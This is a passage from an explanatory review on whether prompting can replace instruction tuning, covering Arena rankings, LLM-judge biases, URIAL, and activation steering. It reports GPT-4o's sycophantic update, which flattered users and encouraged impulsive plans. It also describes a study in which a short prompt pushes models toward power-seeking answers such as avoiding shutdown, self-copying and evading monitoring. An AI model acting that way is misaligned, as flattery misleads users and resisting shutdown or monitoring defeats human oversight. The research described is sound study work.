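Chance alone could plausibly produce an advantage close to the estimated 11 points. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, which is roughly what we would expect after 4,000 votes. The best copy will score about 10 points too high on average, and later votes will remove this advantage.

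Real versions differ, however, so a company that tries 27 tunings and keeps the winner has found the one that Arena's visitors like best, and its advantage will persist under new votes. Arena regards this as a service, since a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model, but Singh and colleagues call it overfitting. Which description fits depends on whether visitors' votes track what users need, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they do. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena says Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Maverick was customised for human preference. This was the model that fell once Arena corrected for tone and emojis.

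Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, as the paper discloses. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies, including the labs it ranks.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena no longer gives more weight to models that appear more often, and it now publishes a list of retired models. It also discards some votes, such as those from people who vote in statistically odd patterns or try to make a model reveal its name.

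The two most important recommendations were to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), adopts neither. Providers can still test several versions at once, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before release.

By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models. The top scores are so close together that the ranking says little about which model a given user would prefer:

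| Comparison | Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) and Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 7 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 (8th) | 25 | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model | 222 | 78% |

The first lead is within the margin of error. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, gives that margin as 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5 for Argon. The order also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 came first for building web pages, where Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth. Four OpenAI models were in the top ten for web pages, but none was in the top fifteen for chat.

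Arena scores reveal little about the separate effects of prompting and tuning. Nearly every model on Arena is tuned, and a provider may also choose a system prompt for its entry, so the score reflects the combination. One exception is LLaMA 13B, a base model from 2023, which ranks 426th of 427. Three groups tuned it on different data to make Vicuna, Koala and Alpaca, whose 13-billion-parameter versions rank 393rd, 415th and 416th. Tuning improved the ranking in all three cases, but much more for Vicuna than for the other two.

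The operators have started to measure more than votes. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard has ranked models on how they behave in longer tasks, for example whether users have to correct them. Another, from October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

### Language models as judges

Collecting human votes is slow and expensive, whereas a language model can compare thousands of pairs of responses in an afternoon. Most studies of prompting and tuning since 2023 have therefore relied on LLM judges. The usual justification is a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from writing to mathematics. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

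The same paper also described the main biases. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers and then saw them in the opposite order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Two weaker judges nearly always preferred an answer padded with reworded copies of its own list items, though GPT-4 rarely did. Judges also seemed to favour their own writing, but there were too few data to be sure. Position can affect people's ratings too. In 2026, Arena found that visitors who were shown a comparison in the middle of an ordinary chat tended to favour the response on the left, and it added a correction.

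High agreement with people doesn't show that an LLM judge's ratings are right, because both may favor the same qualities. Feuer et al. (2025) compared LLM judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following in *Style Outweighs Substance*, and found no correlation. The judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy.

Researchers can correct a judge for length much as Arena now does. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a formula to the judge's verdicts and uses it to predict what they would be if both responses were equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena didn't yet correct its own scores for length, so the improvement suggests that the judge favored long responses more than people did.

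Such a bias can decide whether a prompt seems to match tuning. Suppose people prefer a tuned model's responses to a prompted model's 60% of the time, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If the prompt asks for detailed, well-formatted answers, and the judge's bias toward such answers shifts the log-odds by 0.4, the judge will report a tie. If the tuned model gives the longer responses instead, the same bias will turn 60% into 69%. Even an unbiased judge could report a tie when the true figure is 60%, because with only one verdict on each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, the margin of error near 50% is about 11 points.

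A claim that a prompt matches tuning is therefore weak if it rests only on an LLM judge's win rate. It is stronger if the judge compared each pair in both orders, the result holds for responses of equal length, and something other than the judge checked the facts. Preferably, the judge should also have had no part in the tuning. For example, Olmo 3's developers used an LLM judge to choose some of their training pairs, and an LLM judge also measured the model's later gain in chat quality. Part of that gain may reflect preferences common to both rounds of judging.

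### The flattering GPT-4o

Biases in preference ratings can do more harm in training than in testing. OpenAI described one case in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The training added several elements, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It said users' ratings had probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

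The update had done well in automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the update.

The formula for preference training shows how a mild bias in ratings could have such a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users prefer a flattering response to a plain one 62% of the time, which is a reward difference of about 0.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering response by exp(5), or about 148. A model that flattered users in 1% of its responses before training would do so in about 60% afterward. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, since they would only measure the same preference more precisely.

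OpenAI first tried to repair the model by changing ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. It evidently didn't think this was enough, because on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI gave no figures for how much flattery remained under the new prompt, so the case is only weak evidence about how far a prompt can undo the effects of training.

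### Whose preferences count

Even careful and well-informed raters can want different things, and an average may hide this. Suppose one group, 70% of raters, prefers response A 65% of the time, and the remaining raters prefer response B 80% of the time. Overall, A wins 51.5% of comparisons, which looks like indifference although both groups have clear preferences. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't show the split either.

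The result also depends on who does the rating. InstructGPT's raters were contractors, and Arena's are visitors to its site. If the second group in the example made up half the raters, B would win by 57.5% to 42.5%.

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of people in five countries, 15,000 in all, and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied significantly more than the models' responses.

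Recruiting more varied raters isn't enough to fix this. If both responses in a pair express much the same values, a rater with different values can't show that by choosing either one. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual ways of collecting preference data fail for this reason. When they prompted a model to write deliberately different responses for people to choose between, preference training became significantly better at learning what different groups wanted.

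## Can a good prompt replace instruction tuning?

The best prefix in OpenAI's contest closed only about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. But its author had only an hour to write it, and other researchers have since put more work into prompts for better base models. On a single everyday question, a base model with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens can do nearly as well as some tuned models. It usually does worse than they do on follow-up questions, mathematics and programming, and it falls well short of models with newer, more elaborate tuning.

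### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument for prompting starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning only teaches it which format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

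"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without preference training. The researchers took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an academic collection. The questions varied, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. These four models had different base models from LIMA's, so a comparison with the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples is more informative. The crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA in that comparison.

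LIMA was trained on 1,000 single exchanges, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten test conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. They argue that 30 dialogues were too few to teach the model to converse, so it must have had most of the ability already.

LIMA's results are evidence that a model needs little tuning, but they don't show that tuning is unnecessary. LIMA was also less reliable than commercial models, and an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak response.

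### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did without the training. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. A tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals. The differences were largest at the start of a response.

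These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. In a 200-token response, the base model would have ranked a different token first at about 45 positions. It was also given the tuned model's opening. An opening such as "Thank you for asking!" is good evidence that an assistant is answering, which is the kind of evidence a prompt supplies.

Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL to do the job of instruction tuning. It opens with a few rules telling the model to be helpful, honest and safe, then gives three questions with answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The answers are friendly and well organised, and the last is a refusal that offers better advice. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every request.

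GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did slightly better than tuning on the two stronger base models. With the prompt, the smaller Llama 2 did worse overall than its tuned version, almost entirely because of safety, but it was slightly ahead on helpfulness.

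The style of the examples made a large difference. With plain, brief answers in the examples, the smaller Llama 2 averaged only 3.18. Choosing the most relevant examples for each request from a collection of 800,000 raised this to 3.72, still well below the score with URIAL's three fixed examples. But the scores partly measure style, since engagement and clarity are two of their six parts, and LLM judges tend to favour attractive formatting. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in every case, and expect that coding, mathematics and agents may still need tuning.

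### Reproducing a tuned model's answers

A high score doesn't mean the prompted model gives the same answers as the tuned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this more directly by trying to make base models reproduce the responses of their tuned versions.

Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two responses by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring word endings and very common words. Two responses with 60 such words each, 30 of them shared, would score 30/90, or 0.33. A tuned model rarely words an answer the same way twice, so they used the similarity between its own answers to the same question as the standard. For Llama 2 Chat, this was 0.34 on 50 open-ended questions and 0.36 on 434 controversial ones, such as whether the gender pay gap is a myth. With the best prompts,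 the base model's similarity to Llama 2 Chat was 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones.

This comparison slightly favors the base model, because it uses the closest of five base responses but the average similarity between tuned ones. More importantly, the closest matches came from prompts that summarized the answer the base model had to reproduce. The result is therefore good evidence that the base model can produce such answers, but not that a user could write a prompt to get them. When the base model was prompted with URIAL, which contains no such hints, GPT-4 rated its helpfulness on the controversial questions at 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the tuned model. The experiments also covered only models with 7 billion parameters.

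Lake and colleagues found that tuning made the content of responses more alike, though each response covered more. When asked a controversial question several times, the base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer could vary between attempts. The tuned model usually presented both sides in one longer response. The information that disappeared with tuning was mostly unhelpful.

### Following instructions after training without any

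Another argument for the hypothesis is the surprising finding that models can learn to follow instructions from training data that contains none. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, deleted the requests from LIMA's examples and trained on the responses alone. A model trained this way might see advice to blot a stain with cold water, but not the question it answers.

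An LLM judge compared each model with one given ordinary instruction tuning on the same data, with a correction for response length. The base version of Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of comparisons, while the version trained on responses alone won 43.3%. Equal models would each win 50%, so leaving out the requests reduced performance surprisingly little.

The explanation seems to be that base models can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues gave models a request and two good responses, one of them written for a different request. The base model assigned the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. But the base model seldom writes a good response, because it gives any such response a low probability compared with other continuations of the document. Training on responses raises the probability of all such responses, and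 the base model's existing ranking then favours the one that fits the request.

Training on a single narrow task also worked to some extent. Llama 2 models trained only on maths problems won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests, and those trained only on poems won 22.9%. The poetry model answered in prose when asked how American states got their names. Training on chess games didn't help. The resulting model won 2.1% of comparisons and answered almost everything with chess moves.

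Hewitt and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without any training. They point out that a base model may agree with a tuned one on most tokens and still be hard to correct. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which of the other moves to change could require a strong program. To test whether the correction is simple, they wrote three rules that add to or subtract from the base model's token scores:

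- The end marker gains score as the response gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens gain or lose a fixed amount. For example, "I" and "We" lose score because base models often used them to begin a refusal.
- Every token already in the response loses score.

If the rules give a token a total score r, its new probability is:

new probability = old probability × exp(r) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the solution for preference training with β = 1, except that it applies to single tokens and people wrote the rewards by hand. With all three rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

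These experiments support prompting only indirectly, because neither the rules nor the training on responses is a prompt. They suggest that a base model is close to following instructions and that many small changes will get it part of the way there. A model with a 24% win rate still loses roughly three out of four comparisons to a model tuned on about 1,000 examples.

### Follow-up questions and newer models

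*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against prompts as a replacement for instruction tuning. It compares nine base models prompted with URIAL to their official tuned versions, and includes GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI does not release to the public. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marked each response out of 10, the tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 when tuned, and GPT-4 averaged 6.50 and 8.99.

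| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two rows show models that Lin and colleagues had used, and their scores on first questions confirm the original finding that URIAL can match tuning. For the other models, tuning leads by a point or more on first questions and by much more on follow-ups.

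The gap grew mainly because tuned models improved. On first questions, Llama 3 70B did about as well with URIAL as Llama 2 70B had, but its tuned version scored 1.6 points higher. Developers had improved their tuning between the two releases, while URIAL stayed the same. URIAL's examples may also suit some base models better than others. Zhao and colleagues searched for extra examples that helped one model, but those examples did not consistently help two others.

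The gap also varies by subject. Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL scored 9.00 on humanities questions, against 9.80 for the tuned version. In mathematics the scores were 3.25 and 6.50, and in coding 4.35 and 6.40.

URIAL is weak on follow-up questions partly because all three of its examples stop after one answer. Zhao and colleagues kept these examples and added three more with two exchanges each, under a separate label. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.71, closing more than half the gap to the tuned version. For Mistral 7B v0.2, it closed a little under half the gap. LIMA had a similar weakness, and adding 30 dialogues to its training set largely fixed it, so both prompts and small training sets need to include conversations.

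### What the examples contribute

An answer can help because of what it says or because of how it looks. To separate these effects, Zhao and colleagues rearranged URIAL's three questions and answers and measured the score on first questions:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
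| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| The same answers, each under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Earlier research on classification found that examples with random labels work nearly as well as correctly labeled ones. This doesn't hold for open-ended requests, where most kinds of mismatched answers did more harm than leaving the examples out. With six examples instead of three, moving each answer to the wrong question reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. Presumably the model learns from such a prompt that answers are unrelated to the questions above them.

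Answers without questions worked almost as well as complete examples. This agrees with Hewitt and colleagues' result for training and suggests that examples mainly show the model what kind of text to write. The model can already work out which answer belongs to which question, unless the prompt contains evidence to the contrary.

Some of URIAL's apparent success also came from the decoding settings rather than the prompt. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Unlike temperature, this penalty can change which token is most probable, and it resembles one of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules. With these settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. At higher temperatures the base model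 did much worse, while the tuned model's score hardly changed.

But the small difference between 6.61 and 7.00 probably understates how much examples help. Without examples, the same base model won 2.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a larger test that compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. One example from a high-quality dataset raised this to 12.0%, and ten raised it to 14.9%. MT-Bench may be less sensitive to these differences because it has only 80 first-turn questions and scores each response separately.

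### The same examples in a prompt or in training

URIAL uses three examples, while the official tuned models learned from far larger datasets. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same data. Zhao and colleagues took examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and used them either in the prompt or for supervised fine-tuning. The prompt could hold up to 50 examples for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 250 for Llama 3.1 8B, while fine-tuning used between 3 and 4,000 examples.

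On first questions, prompting did well when examples were scarce. For Mistral, prompting and instruction tuning scored almost the same with up to 50 examples. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. A developer with 20 good examples would therefore gain little on single questions by tuning on those examples instead of putting them in a prompt, and might get worse results.

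But prompts stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, even when there was room for many more. Choosing the examples carefully helped more than adding them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the best, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more rounds raised it to 7.81, not far below the tuned version's 8.27. They chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench, which would inflate the gain, although the AlpacaEval 2 score also improved slightly. With training, by contrast, Mistral kept improving up to 4,000 examples.

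Prompting and instruction tuning differed most on follow-up questions. The SkillMix examples were all single exchanges, and adding more of them to the prompt made answers to follow-ups worse, eventually worse than with no prompt. Training on the same examples improved those answers, and Mistral trained this way nearly matched its official tuned version. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model copies the style of its examples too closely. The result also fits the view of a prompt as evidence, since fifty conversations that end after one answer are good evidence that the next one will too.

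In a measurement on just 25 examples, URIAL noticeably changed Mistral's next-token probabilities for only the first few tokens of a response. After that, they were almost the same as the base model's. Training, even on three examples, changed them throughout the response. In a long response, the prompted model may therefore go back to writing much as the base model would, given the text so far.

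### Does tuning also teach skills?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a few examples are not enough to bring a model to its best score on every task, as they would be if tuning taught only format. They tuned Llama 3 8B on a growing number of worked solutions to grade-school maths problems and sorted its mistakes by type. Formatting errors had almost stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

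They also tuned the model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA-tuned model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the maths-tuned model solved 46.5%. An LLM judge still preferred the LIMA-tuned model's responses 84.4% of the time, apparently because they read more like a chatbot's. LIMA's own results came from preference ratings, so a weakness of this kind could have gone undetected.

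Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. A defender could reply that the extra examples only made the model use its existing skills more reliably. Higher scores alone can't show which view is right, just as they couldn't for Olmo 3's gains in maths. The two sides also use "knowledge" and "capabilities" in different senses, and the original hypothesis defines neither term.

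### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. They ask how long a program has to be to reach a certain score on a task, if it can use the model's weights for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which P, using θ, scores at least δ on T

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program whose length is measured in bits. If C is small, the weights already contain most of what the task requires. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

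The program is a Python script together with any data it needs, and standard software libraries don't count. It can adapt the model in three ways:

- It can contain a prompt and put it before every question.
- It can contain training examples and tune the model on them before answering.
- It can contain weights that someone has already trained, usually as a small LoRA adapter.

The text of prompts and training examples is compressed using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.001 takes about 10. This is the pretraining loss, with logarithms to base 2. A surprising fact therefore takes more bits than text the model already expects. In an ordinary LoRA adapter, each number takes 16 bits, so a million numbers take 16 million bits.

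The base models alone solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of a program this short is the script. The scripts for prompting, for example, take 3,704 bits without a prompt. Reaching 78.4% took a program of roughly 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long, and the longest programs did not do substantially better.

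These figures show why both sides could find support in the data. Most of the improvement takes very little information, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. The last few points take far more, which is why Raghavendra and colleagues saw scores keep rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret their results as supporting the hypothesis, but they don't set a number of bits below which adaptation counts as superficial.

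Prompts were best only among the shortest programs, where the gains were usually modest. Programs that trained the model on a selection of examples were best at medium lengths, and adapters were best among the longest. So a prompt is an efficient way to use a few hundred or a few thousand bits, but training is a better way to use more than that.

Instruction tuning greatly reduced the program length needed. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score and 25 million to reach its best score on instructions that a program can check. After tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Tuning thus stores information in the weights that a user of the base model would have to supply separately, often in larger amounts than a prompt can use well.

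The data used to tune these models included training material for both tasks, which could explain part of the drop. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore ran further tests on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The measurements are also only upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. This matters most for prompts, because the search covered only one handwritten prompt in the style of URIAL and few-shot prompts with varying numbers of examples. A better search might extend the range in which prompts do better. The measure also excludes the work of finding a program, so a short prompt that took months to discover counts the same as one of equal length that took a minute.

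### Base models that have already seen chats

Many recent base models, including Olmo 3's, were pretrained on some instruction data. In the Bayesian account, this should make prompts work better, because transcripts of a helpful assistant have a higher prior probability. But a prompt that makes such a model act as an assistant is partly relying on early instruction tuning, so its success doesn't show what prompting can do alone.

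Two of the results above don't depend on developers deliberately adding such data. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiment on the February 2024 version of OLMo 7B, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in pretraining. Training it on responses alone gave a win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as Llama 2's. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly used Olmo 3 as it was after the first stage of pretraining, before its developers added the selected text with instructions, so the base model that reached 72.2% in maths had not been trained on that text. The tuned Olmo 3 had been, so some of the drop in program length may come from late pretraining rather than tuning.

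Newer base models are not obviously easier to prompt. Llama 3 70B did worse overall with URIAL than Llama 2 70B, and the base version of Ministral 3, from December 2025, still answered a history question with user names from a homework site. But these models differ in more than the amount of chat text in their pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Olmo 3 allows a more direct test because its developers documented each stage separately. Researchers could give the same prompt to the model just before and just after it trained on the selected text, then compare both with the tuned version on first questions and follow-ups.

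## What can prompts change in a tuned model, and where do they fail?

Tuned models can answer without a prompt like URIAL, so people use prompts to get a particular kind of answer, for example one that is shorter, more cheerful, or leaves out a certain topic. Tuned models usually follow a single instruction of this kind, but they are less reliable with dozens of instructions or in long conversations. Telling a model that it is an expert can also lower its accuracy.

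### Prompts against activation steering

One way to judge how much a prompt can do is to compare it with methods that act on the network directly. Activation steering changes a model's internal number vectors (its activations) while it runs, leaving the weights and the prompt alone. In the simplest version, called difference-in-means, researchers average the activations for texts that express a concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. The result is a vector w. While the model writes, software adds a multiple of w to the activations h at each position:

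new h = h + α × w

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods of this kind with prompting and fine-tuning. The task was to make tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. There were 500 concepts. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and for fine-tuning there were 72 example responses per concept. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

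score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A fluent, relevant answer that only half expresses the concept scores 1.5. If any of the three parts is 0, the whole score is 0.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.89 |
| Best fine-tuning method (LoReFT) | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.62 |
| Best activation method (ReFT-r1) | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.17 |

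Prompting scored highest, although no method came close to 2. It scored much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one (1.07 against about 0.71), while LoRA scored slightly lower on the larger model. Each concept had only 72 examples, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning on larger datasets.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes the last row of the table. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into thousands of labelled features, and steering strengthens one of them. The paper found that this method comes close to LoRA when the features are better selected and labelled. But LoRA was itself well behind prompting in AxBench.

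The gap also depends on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested three levels of detail. At the first level, the goal might be to show enthusiasm. At the second, it is to show enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and at the third, to use the word "hooray". The scores below are harmonic means out of 4 for Gemma 2 9B, averaged here over the three domains tested (personality, sentiment and language features):

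| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Trained steering vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

At the coarsest level, activation steering did as well as a prompt. When the goal was an exact word, steering with difference-in-means was hardly better than doing nothing, while the prompt worked as well as before. This is unsurprising, since a prompt can contain the word. The other two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

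### What a prompt does to the activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does inside the network that a fixed vector doesn't. They had a model write a response under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They then ran the model over the same response with and without the instruction and took the difference at each token:

effect at token i = activations with the instruction − activations without it

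The effect was strong at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and the points where the text could turn towards flattery or away from it, and close to zero at many others. Ordinary activation steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a method that sets the strength of the push at each token from the activations already there:

new h = h + α × max(0, h·u + b) × w

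This method learns u, b and w from cases where a prompt worked. When applied at every layer, it scored higher than prompting on the tested parts of AxBench, with 0.87 against 0.73 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.12 against 1.08 on the larger. On the smaller model, however, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

They also tested formatting instructions from IFEval, where a program can check compliance, and concluded that prompting remains stronger for complex instructions. But the gap was large on only one of the four models. The prompt led by 86% to 72% on Gemma 2 9B, while the two methods were within four points of each other on the other three. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single direction can't represent. When those instructions were excluded, the new method beat prompting on three of the four models.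 Combining a single-layer version of the method with the prompt raised accuracy from 62–86% to 83–93%, but made the output somewhat less coherent.

Steering doesn't have to last long, either. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks for only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and in some cases only at that token. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the models' other abilities, with results competitive with prompting. The first words of a response shape the rest, so a small early change can have a large effect.

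### Raising and lowering power-seeking answers

Prompts can also change answers that matter for safety. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or evading monitoring. Each scenario ended with one of two short instructions. One told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent, accept being overridden, and not deceive, resist shutdown or replicate.

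With the first addition, an automatic judge classed 58 of 71 answers (81.69%) from the instruct version of Qwen3 30B as power-seeking, compared with 2 (2.82%) with the second. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but smaller ones in the same results mean little. For example, the 4-billion-parameter version's 4.23% is only one answer more than the 30B version's 2.82%.

Hoscilowicz didn't report results with neither addition, so it isn't clear how far each one moved the model from its normal behaviour. The second addition also named much of the conduct the judge was looking for. The test therefore shows that the model obeys an explicit ban in the same prompt, at least when it only has to describe what it would do. It also shows, as Hoscilowicz points out, that a malicious user could push the model the other way just as easily.

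### Sensitivity to wording

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can get different results. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises a test by Dong and colleagues, who rewrote IFEval tasks in several close variants by paraphrasing them, restructuring the constraint, or adding a distraction. A model got credit only if it succeeded on every variant of a task. Scores fell by up to 61.8% of their original value. The score of GPT-5, the most robust model tested, fell by 18.3%.

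Part of this drop comes from the stricter scoring. If a model has a 95% chance of success on each of four variants, whatever the wording, and the outcomes are independent, it will pass all four only 81% of the time. A user who runs one prompt once would have a 95% chance of success. The stricter figure matters more to a company whose customers phrase the same request in many ways.

A more sophisticated prompting technique doesn't reliably help. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested four techniques with GPT-4o mini on 200 questions from each of six datasets. A bare instruction averaged 74.5%. Adding 200 fixed examples raised the average to 77.8%, and adding the five examples most similar to each question, from a pool of 300, raised it to 78.3%. Automatically rewriting the instruction gave about 74%.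 No technique was best on every dataset, and the best technique on each dataset was never significantly better than the second best.

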